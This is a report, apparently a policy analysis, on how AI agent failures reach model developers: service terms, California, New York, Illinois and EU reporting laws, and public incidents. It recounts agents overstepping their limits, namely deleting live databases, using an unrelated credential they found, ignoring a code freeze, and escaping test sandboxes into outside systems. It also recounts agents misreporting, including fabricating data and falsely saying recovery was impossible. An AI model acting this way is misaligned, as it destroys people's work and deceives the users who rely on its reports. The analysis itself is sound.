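| An agent deletes the customer's own data by mistake | The services agreement and service terms require no report |

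OpenAI makes customers that choose zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for any legally required moderation and reporting, and for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. The law determines who receives the reports, and the recipient need not be OpenAI. The customers whose activity OpenAI can see least therefore have more duties to supervise their own users, but this condition does not require them to tell OpenAI when an agent fails.

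Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud required them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information that supported compliance with its usage policy, including requests to verify how they were using the service (Anthropic, 2024). Such a clause obliges a customer to answer only after Anthropic asks, and Anthropic would not know to ask about an unnoticed failure.

### Liability, confidentiality and feedback

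OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to judge the model's output. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes customers solely responsible for how they use outputs and for checking that the outputs are accurate and suitable. An archived version of Anthropic's business terms also leaves customers to decide where a person should review outputs, and requires them to warn their own users that the model's factual statements may be false.

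OpenAI caps each side's liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and generally excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. The January 2026 version of its terms keeps both limits, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, require the customer to defend Anthropic against third-party claims about data the customer supplied or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

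Confidentiality terms give a customer some protection when it reports a failure to the developer. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI may share a customer's confidential information with third parties only in limited circumstances. The freight company could therefore describe its database to OpenAI with some assurance, though its contracts with its own clients might still forbid it to share their details. Speaking publicly is harder because the same agreement bars either side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other" without written permission. A post about an agent deleting a database might count as such a statement, so a cautious lawyer would advise against publishing one without permission.

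Under the feedback clause, OpenAI may use a customer's feedback without restriction or payment. But OpenAI also promises not to use customer content, such as prompts and outputs, to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. A transcript attached to a complaint could plausibly fall under either rule. Before sending one, the freight company would want OpenAI to confirm in writing which rule applied, which is a lot of work when the company has already restored the table.

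### Ways to send a report

A customer that wants to report a failure anyway has several channels, most of which exist for some other purpose.

A support ticket is the most general way to report a failure. Customers can still file one under zero data retention (ZDR), though a description of the failure fits OpenAI's category of system data better than a pasted transcript does.

Feedback tools inside a product, such as Claude Code's /feedback command, are awkward for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), because they send the developer session text that the customer arranged for it not to keep. The engineer who saw the failure could send the session in seconds but may not have the authority to do so.

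OpenAI also has a reporting feature in ChatGPT for customised chatbots and business agents that violate its usage policies, but an agent's accidental error doesn't fit that category. Security mailboxes and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, have a similar limit because they are mainly for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The dropped table probably wouldn't qualify unless the freight company could show how someone might trigger the deletion on purpose.

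Large customers often have an account manager, who can find the right engineer but may instead treat the matter as a sales problem. A customer seeking compensation from OpenAI must first fill in a dispute form, and if the two sides cannot settle within sixty days, the case can go to binding arbitration. OpenAI learns of the failure this way, but as a legal claim about money.

A customer has to identify the run that went wrong, whichever channel it uses to report the failure. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises companies to store an ID with each request so that they can find specific content in their own systems. Anthropic gives this advice to help customers catch people who break its rules, and it does not ask for reports of agent failures, but the same IDs would let the freight company find the request that produced the deletion. Under ZDR, the company would also have to supply the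 transcript.

### When another company stands in between

Because the freight company bought its agent from a tool maker, it may have no contract with the developer. If the developer were OpenAI, the "Customer" in OpenAI's agreement would be the tool maker, and the freight company's engineer would be one of the tool maker's "End Users". The tool maker would be responsible to OpenAI for all activity under its account. The agreement would require it to tell OpenAI promptly if it discovered that someone had stolen its access to the model, but not if it learned about the dropped table.

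CoSAI's framework also leaves this gap. It assigns the duty to report anomalies to people who use AI products but don't build them, the group furthest from the developer. The responsibilities it lists for tool makers include guardrails, input checks and access controls, but not forwarding customer complaints.

This wastes the tool maker's view across its customers. Suppose twelve of its 1,000 customers report a dropped table in the same month. The tool maker can see a pattern that no single customer can. It could run the same task on a second model to find out whether the first was at fault, then send the developer one well-documented report instead of twelve vague ones. But its contracts may well include a confidentiality clause like OpenAI's, in which case it would need customers' permission to pass on transcripts. It could still add a confirmation prompt to its own product without their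 permission.

Customers that use Claude through Google's cloud or Amazon Bedrock may have a direct contract with Anthropic even though another company hosts the model, because Anthropic has written its own terms for them. In the Bedrock terms, Anthropic again makes the customer responsible for evaluating outputs. But Anthropic may not hold the records or run the support desk. It advises Bedrock customers that want to keep prompts and responses for evaluation to turn on storage in their own Amazon account. A customer that doesn't may have no transcript to send to anyone. CoSAI notes that Amazon had not published a shared-responsibility model for AI when the framework came out.

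Contracts can pass duties along a chain of companies, as they already do for personal data. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* requires it to impose obligations comparable to its own on every outside firm that processes customers' data for it, and OpenAI remains liable for what those firms do. OpenAI's services agreement has no similar arrangement for passing reports of an agent's mistakes from customers through tool makers to OpenAI.

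### Should the duty follow control?

These terms rest on the reasonable principle that whoever controls a risk should carry the duties that come with it. The freight company chose the task and left the address of a live database in a settings file. It was also the only one that could see that a table had gone missing. A developer that has agreed not to keep the text can hardly promise to notice such failures, and many customers would object if it tried.

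The objection is that the freight company controls its database but not the model. Anthropic trains Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over assuming. Such training might have prevented the deletion, but customers who use a model through a developer's service can't train it this way. Even if the freight company removes the address from the settings file and the tool maker adds its confirmation prompt, the unchanged model may drop a similar table at another company that uses a different maker's tool.

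A defender of the current terms could reply that many failures have little to do with the model. The freight company, for example, would have lost nothing with a read-only password. If every customer had to report every failure, developers would receive thousands of reports about badly chosen permissions and would struggle to find the few that revealed a fault in the model.

That is a good argument for a threshold, but it assumes that the customer can tell the two kinds of failure apart. The freight company has seen only one deletion, so it cannot know whether the model drops tables like this in one run out of ten or one out of ten thousand. That rate matters a great deal to whether the model needs correcting. Finding it takes repeated tests or reports from many customers, and the developer is best placed to bring those together. Control therefore justifies making the customer responsible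 for noticing a failure and limiting the damage, but it is a much weaker reason for reports to go no further than the customer or the tool maker.

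## When does the law require a report?

No contract term required the freight company to report its deleted table. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union don't require it to either. The three American laws put the duty to report on the developer. The EU law includes a duty for customers to report, but it starts in December 2027 at the earliest and covers only some uses of AI.

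### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

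According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois enacted SB 315 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| Law | Who receives the developer's report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
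|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | "discovering" the incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
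| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority. Every frontier developer has to report, but the penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

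The Illinois duty to report incidents seems to begin when the law takes effect, on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028. In the act itself, however, the 2028 date applies to safety frameworks and audits, and the section on incident reports has no date of its own.

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. Any one of these events qualifies:

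- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

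"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

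Summaries can make these laws sound broader than they are. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists "loss of control of a system" as reportable but omits the condition about death or injury, which is in the definitions of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill as it went through the Illinois General Assembly.

The freight company's deletion meets none of the four definitions. Nobody was hurt. The lost records might count as property damage, since all three laws include intangible property, but a day's entries that two colleagues can retype are worth far less than a billion dollars. The agent wrongly told the engineer that it had removed only unused tables, but the deception clause covers only deception of the developer, so an agent could repeatedly misreport its work to customers without triggering it.

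### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act uses a much lower threshold. Springlex's online edition, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, includes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one where an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

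The Act calls the customer the "deployer". The "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The tool maker is the provider of the freight company's agent, while the developer is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model.

| Duty | Who tells whom | What starts the clock | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
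| Article 26 | The customer tells the system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Having "identified a serious incident" | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Article 73 | The system's provider tells the national regulator | The provider "or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on paper |
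| Article 55 | The developer of a model with systemic risk tells the EU's AI Office | Not fixed in the article | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

Among these laws, only Article 26 requires a customer to tell a supplier about a failure. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are mostly AI used in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and emergency dispatch, or as a safety component of a regulated product. A coding agent that cleans up a test database isn't on the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Its preamble says that a system meant only for purposes such as automation, convenience or efficiency does not qualify.

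Even when Article 26 applies, the customer's report goes to the tool maker, and neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires the tool maker to pass it on to the developer. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is usually both provider and deployer, so it has only the authorities to inform.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. The duty applies even when a system is not high-risk, so an ordinary coding agent can be the source of a reportable incident. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose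 AI models*.

The form follows Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The code sets deadlines that run from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

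The code also goes further than the American laws by asking developers to look for incidents. It suggests that they review press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and downstream companies to report to them.

Even if the developer heard about the deleted table, the loss would count as a serious incident only if the harm to property was "serious". Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 takes into account how significant the damaged property was and how permanent the damage is. The freight company had everything back by lunchtime, so the harm was almost certainly not serious. It could have been if the company had had no backup and had permanently lost years of dispute records. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out that the guidance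 does not deal with general-purpose models, so it is only an indication here.

Breaches of Article 26 or Article 55 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face lower ceilings under Article 26. National rules set most penalties under Article 73, but the AI Office can impose fines on the same scale for the systems it supervises directly.

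### The dates the EU postponed

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the planned start of incident reporting for high-risk systems. The July amendment then postponed the three sections of Chapter III of the Act that classify systems as high-risk, set technical requirements for them, and list the duties of providers and deployers. These sections, which include Article 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

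The EU did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, so formally, providers of high-risk systems already have to report serious incidents. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so it is hard to see which providers a regulator could hold to this duty before December 2027.

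High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Agent products change often, so many will probably lose this exemption quickly. Lawyers will no doubt argue about whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change.

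### An injury and a two-billion-dollar loss

Suppose an ambulance service uses an agent to sort emergency calls. The agent wrongly closes a call as a duplicate. The ambulance arrives forty minutes late, and the patient survives with permanent brain damage.

This is a serious incident under EU law. Sorting emergency calls is a listed high-risk use, and the agent's mistake led at least indirectly to serious harm to someone's health. From December 2027, the service would have to inform the tool maker immediately, and the tool maker would have to inform the regulator. Article 55 would already require the developer to report the case if it learned of it.

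The American laws require a report even if only one person is injured, but only if "loss of control" of the model caused the injury. None of the three laws defines that phrase. An agent that makes a mistake while doing its assigned task doesn't obviously fit. If the dispatcher had told the agent to stop closing calls and it had continued, the argument for a report would be much stronger.

Suppose that nobody is hurt, but an agent at a very large logistics group wipes its order records and every backup, and the group loses $2 billion. That loss is over the billion-dollar threshold, which doesn't count any fall in the group's share price. But the model must also have been doing one of the things the law lists. An accidental deletion by an agent with a valid password isn't theft or extortion, and few people would call it a cyberattack. If the agent had got round a block on its permissions, it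 might have evaded its user's control. If it had only misread a settings file, the developer could reasonably conclude that no report was required.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU, Articles 26 and 73 | EU, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company's table, restored by lunch | No | No | No |
| Late ambulance, agent made a mistake | Probably not | Yes, once the postponed rules apply | Yes |
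| Late ambulance, agent ignored an order to stop | Probably yes | Yes, once the postponed rules apply | Yes |
| $2 billion lost through a mistaken deletion | Probably not | Only if the system is high-risk | Yes |

### What happens if nobody tells the developer

Each "yes" for a developer assumes that the developer knows about the incident. Suppose that on 1 March the ambulance agent did ignore an order to stop, and that the service tells the developer on 1 June. In California, the developer's report is due by 16 June. In New York and Illinois, the report is due by 4 June if the message contains enough detail to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. If the developer never hears of the incident from the service or anyone else, no deadline starts, and the developer breaks no reporting rule by not filing.

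Lawmakers had a good reason to count the deadline from discovery, since it would be unfair to fine a company for not reporting something it didn't know about. SB 53 as enacted does this, but an analysis of it from the California Legislature describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". On that rule, the developer's report would have been due on 16 March, eleven weeks before it heard about the incident.

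The trigger words still matter once the developer has some information. If the ambulance service sends a short email saying that the agent ignored three orders to stop and a patient was harmed, that could be enough to start the 72 hours under the New York and Illinois wording. In California, the developer might argue that it has discovered only an allegation and can't discover a critical safety incident until it has seen the logs. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the customer holds those logs and may decide not to send them.

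Article 73 might avoid this problem, because its deadline can run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. On one reading, the provider's deadline starts running once the customer knows of the incident. A tool maker whose customer stayed silent for three months would then have missed a deadline it didn't know about, so tool makers would have a strong reason to press customers for quick reports. On the other reading, the words cover only cases where the customer files the report itself, as Article 26 provides when it can't reach the provider. The text in the European Commission's *Article 73* doesn't settle which reading is correct. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the deadline only as 15 days after companies become aware. Neither reading helps the model's developer, which is usually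 not the provider of the system.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, the state laws require it to publish a way for people to contact it. Large developers must also describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Customers don't have to use the contact, and nothing requires developers to ask customers about failures. A developer that stores less data and asks customers fewer questions therefore has less to report. Customers have strong privacy reasons for demanding zero data retention (ZDR), so it would be wrong to infer that developers offer it to reduce what they must report, but the law does nothing to offset its effect on reporting.

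Customers can also report directly to the state, because all three laws set up a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The agencies must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. They can pass reports to other public bodies, but the laws don't provide for passing them to the developer. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. The agencies will publish anonymised, aggregate summaries every year, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois, but a developer would struggle to reproduce a failure from these.

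### Reports that go to other regulators

Older laws are more likely than the AI laws to cover the freight company's deletion. The table of delivery disputes probably contained customers' names and addresses. Under the GDPR, accidental loss of personal data is a breach even if no outsider sees the data. A company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Losing a table of disputes for a few hours probably falls under that exception, but the company would still have to record the breach internally. American state laws on data breaches mostly concern outsiders who obtain personal data, so a deletion alone usually wouldn't count.

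Banks and insurers in the EU must separately report major computer incidents to their financial regulator under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The AI Act requires less reporting where rules like these apply. According to A&O Shearman, an AI failure in financial services needs an additional report under the AI Act only if it affects fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory loan decisions. In the United States, listed companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

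None of these duties requires a company to tell the developer anything. A bank whose agent corrupts its payment records might file a detailed report with its regulator, including a timeline and a root cause, while the developer hears nothing. The regulator will want to know whether the bank is stable and its clients are safe, but it has little reason to ask how often the same model makes the same mistake elsewhere.

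These duties also take up the time of the people who would report to the developer. In the first three days after a serious failure, a customer's lawyers and security staff may be preparing notices with legal deadlines and fines attached, and they will probably finish those before sending the developer a voluntary message.

### Should the thresholds be lower?

The California Legislature's analysis describes SB 53's reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". One practical reason to limit reports to such events is that a lower threshold would overwhelm a state office with minor reports, just as it would a developer. If 100,000 companies ran agents and each reported one minor failure a month, the state would receive 1.2 million reports a year. A reviewer who read twenty a day for 220 working days would get through 4,400, so the state would need about 270 reviewers.

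The objection to these thresholds is that they depend on how much harm followed, which can be mostly luck. Because the freight company had a backup from Monday night, its agent's deletion was an annoyance that no AI law covers. If the backup had failed, the agent would have issued exactly the same command, but the deletion might have been a serious incident in the EU. The developer would need to correct the same behaviour in either case. A law that requires reports only after serious harm therefore excludes early examples of the fault that did little damage.

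I find the argument about volume convincing for reports to a government office but much weaker for reports to developers. Developers already run support desks for large numbers of customers and can sort complaints by model and type of failure. The American laws have no such lower tier. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but only if the incidents are critical.

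Article 26 of the EU AI Act has an earlier trigger. If a customer has "reason to consider" that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, and stop using the system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* takes the phrase to mean reasonable grounds for concern, without confirmed harm. From December 2027, an ambulance service that notices a wrongly closed call in time and still sends the ambulance may therefore have to report the near miss. The freight company still wouldn't have to report, because its agent isn't high-risk and the missing table put nobody in danger.

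## How have agent failures in companies come to light?

Contracts and laws rarely require anyone to disclose an agent failure publicly, so outsiders know mainly about the failures that somebody chose to disclose. Two founders posted about theirs on X. Other failures reached the press from inside large companies, sometimes months later and in versions that the company disputed. Because the public cases are a selected sample, they can show how news of a failure gets out, but not how many failures there are.

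### Founders who posted on X

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He blogged about the experience on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had ignored a code freeze and deleted the whole database. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

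The agent's messages made the damage harder to assess. According to Lemkin, as reported by SFist (2025), the agent fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. He seems to have believed the last claim, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to a Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog.

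Lemkin tagged Replit in his post, so the company could learn of the failure when the public did. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin's post didn't mention the company that had trained the model behind the agent. If that company's staff learned of the deletion from X, they did so without logs or a model version.

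PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to run their bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume held the live database, which was deleted in nine seconds, along with every recent backup that Crane could find.

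Crane went to Railway first. Within ten minutes he had tagged its chief executive on X, and the chief executive replied that this should not have been possible. Thirty hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He had spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. He then published the whole story, invited reporters to contact him and said he had spoken to lawyers.

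Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the post had more than 6.8 million views by 30 April. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive finding out. This is odd because the chief executive had answered the first alert on Friday. Perhaps he did not grasp how serious the problem was until the long post spread.

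*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, gives the company's account. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. It also keeps off-site disaster backups, and the agent's request had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen.

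The customer worked out this repair with its hosting company, which had neither built the agent nor trained the model. The earliest contact with Cursor or Anthropic that Crane or Leib mentions is ABC News asking both companies for comment, though staff at both may well have seen the post sooner. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility to a later article. Railway's new delay protects its customers, but Anthropic can't learn from it how often the model uses a credential that it happens to find.

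A developer that relied on the founders' first posts would also have got important facts wrong. Lemkin and Crane both believed they had permanently lost data that they later recovered. Both also published messages in which their agents confessed to breaking instructions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that an AI system generates such statements from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation. A confession is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted. Some details also became muddled as the stories spread. Leib calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" and writes that Cursor uses the new guardrails, which Railway had built for its own platform.

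In a smaller case from September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of one developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the deletion to a kind of link that makes one folder appear inside another. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so there was no separate tool maker between the user and Anthropic.

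### News from inside large companies

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. They said the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper published their account in February 2026, according to GeekWire. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

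Amazon quickly published a rebuttal. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in only one of 39 regions. Amazon called it "brief" but gave no duration, and said no customer had enquired about it.

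These versions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon disputes what caused the outage, but does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. An engineer can give an agent too much access, and the agent can then take a destructive step that nobody asked for, as the PocketOS agent did with an overly permissive token. The human mistake explains why the agent was able to do the damage, but the developer would still want to know why the agent chose deletion.

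Amazon's rebuttal was less reliable on a second event. Employees had told the Financial Times that AI tools had contributed to two disruptions in recent months, and Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The denial was accurate if read narrowly, but someone who read only Amazon's post could easily have concluded that there was no second event.

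Amazon says it now requires peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. In March, the Financial Times published another story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, which mentioned earlier complaints from Amazon engineers that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. A rise in outages can therefore have causes other than agents.

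Amazon was the customer, the tool maker and the cloud platform, so the people who build Kiro could learn of the failure internally. Neither Amazon's statement nor GeekWire's article identifies the model that Kiro was using. An outside model developer could have learned about the deletion from the Financial Times two months later, and still might not have known whether its own model was responsible.

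The Meta incident in March 2026 did less visible damage. An internal agent posted incorrect technical advice on an employee forum without approval, and an employee followed it. Sensitive company and user data was then visible to unauthorized staff for nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta had classed the event as "Sev 1", a label for serious incidents, so it evidently noticed the problem itself. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta later confirmed the incident and said the data had not left the company.

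The agent posted without approval, but a person later made the change that exposed the data. A developer that searched the agent's transcript only for destructive commands would therefore find nothing.

The public databases add little independent evidence about the case. The AI Incident Database lists a single report for its entry and describes the agent as "purportedly similar to OpenClaw", an open-source agent. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, describes the agent as inaccurate and "rogue". The accompanying explanation refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", as if Meta had made it. Although the two entries describe the agent differently, they cover the same event, so counting both would count it twice.

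### A disputed deletion in Sweden

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of an entire season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. Its sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, puts the loss at many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and postponed the premiere to the following year, but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

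After the story appeared, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". She said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, so the editors could re-edit the season. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the cause as disputed, while Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) led with the broadcaster's denial.

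Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, observes that the wording of Lindqvist's denial does not rule out AI involvement, since a person could have told an agent to do something careless. But he also remarks that it has become fashionable to blame AI when things go wrong. Neither he nor Örn identifies an agent or a model, and outsiders cannot determine what happened without logs from Mastiff.

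Leaks can therefore produce false reports of agent failures as well as reveal true ones. A developer that counts every press story as an agent failure may include some in which a person made the mistake. In this case, no developer could check whether its model had been on the server. TV4 spoke publicly about the loss, but Mastiff would have the records.

### Which failures become public

The customers in these cases are a founder trying out a tool in public, a small software company, two of the world's largest technology companies and, if Aftonbladet's sources are right, a television producer. None is a bank, hospital, law firm or government agency. Such organisations also use AI, including the large banks that worked with Anthropic on its new safeguards, so their absence from these cases is not evidence that their agents never fail.

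Lemkin and Crane ran their own companies and could post without asking a communications department. Amazon and Meta have so many employees, and attract so many reporters, that an internal incident has a fair chance of becoming public. Neither is true of a regional hospital, which may also have stronger reasons to keep quiet. If its agent filed test results under the wrong patients for a morning, the staff could correct the records without the press finding out.

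None of these cases became public through a regulatory filing either. That fits the high thresholds in the AI laws, and a bank's report to its financial supervisor is not ordinarily public.

The failures that become public also tend to be sudden and easy to describe. A database deleted in nine seconds makes a good headline, especially if the agent confesses. If an agent rounds invoices incorrectly for six weeks, there is no single moment to post about, and by the time an accountant finds the error, everyone may have forgotten that an agent did the work.

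*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, lists a much larger set of 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. A set this large helps find kinds of failure that four or five famous stories would miss. But it includes only cases that somebody recorded where Cyera could find them, and Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to look for damage. Dividing the 188 cases by the number of agents in use would not give a failure rate.

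Comparing models by how often they appear in the news would be just as misleading, because a popular model whose users name it can have more publicly reported failures than an obscure one that fails more often. Claude appears in the PocketOS story partly because Crane specified which model he had paid for, to preempt the reply that he should have used a better one. Lemkin's post named only Replit, not the underlying model.

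Private reports are the most important gap in the public record. A hundred customers could tell developers about deleted tables through support tickets and account managers, and none of those reports would appear in the press if the developers fixed the problem quietly. The public cases therefore can't show that customers seldom tell developers about failures. Outsiders know that private feedback helped Anthropic find the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 only because Anthropic published an account of them. Few such accounts are public, and developers decide whether to write them.

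### A comparison from testing

In July 2026, Anthropic found serious failures in testing, not in customers' use of agents, without waiting for anyone to complain. It had stored transcripts of the tests, which measured its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and were supposed to have no internet access. A misconfiguration at an evaluation partner let the models reach the real internet, and some gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

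Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that the company found by reviewing its own transcripts. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's live systems. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the evaluation partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

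Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had detected the activity or complained before Anthropic contacted them. A public software registry had automatically removed a harmful package that one of the models uploaded, but Anthropic learned of the incident from its own transcripts. Someone can clean up the result of an agent's action without knowing that an agent was responsible or whom to tell. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it would not have known about these cases in late July and might never have learned of them.

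Although Anthropic had stored the evaluation transcripts, it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them, after the fact. A small sample could easily have missed the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

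Anthropic's full review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it in August in a set of transcripts that its first search had overlooked, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

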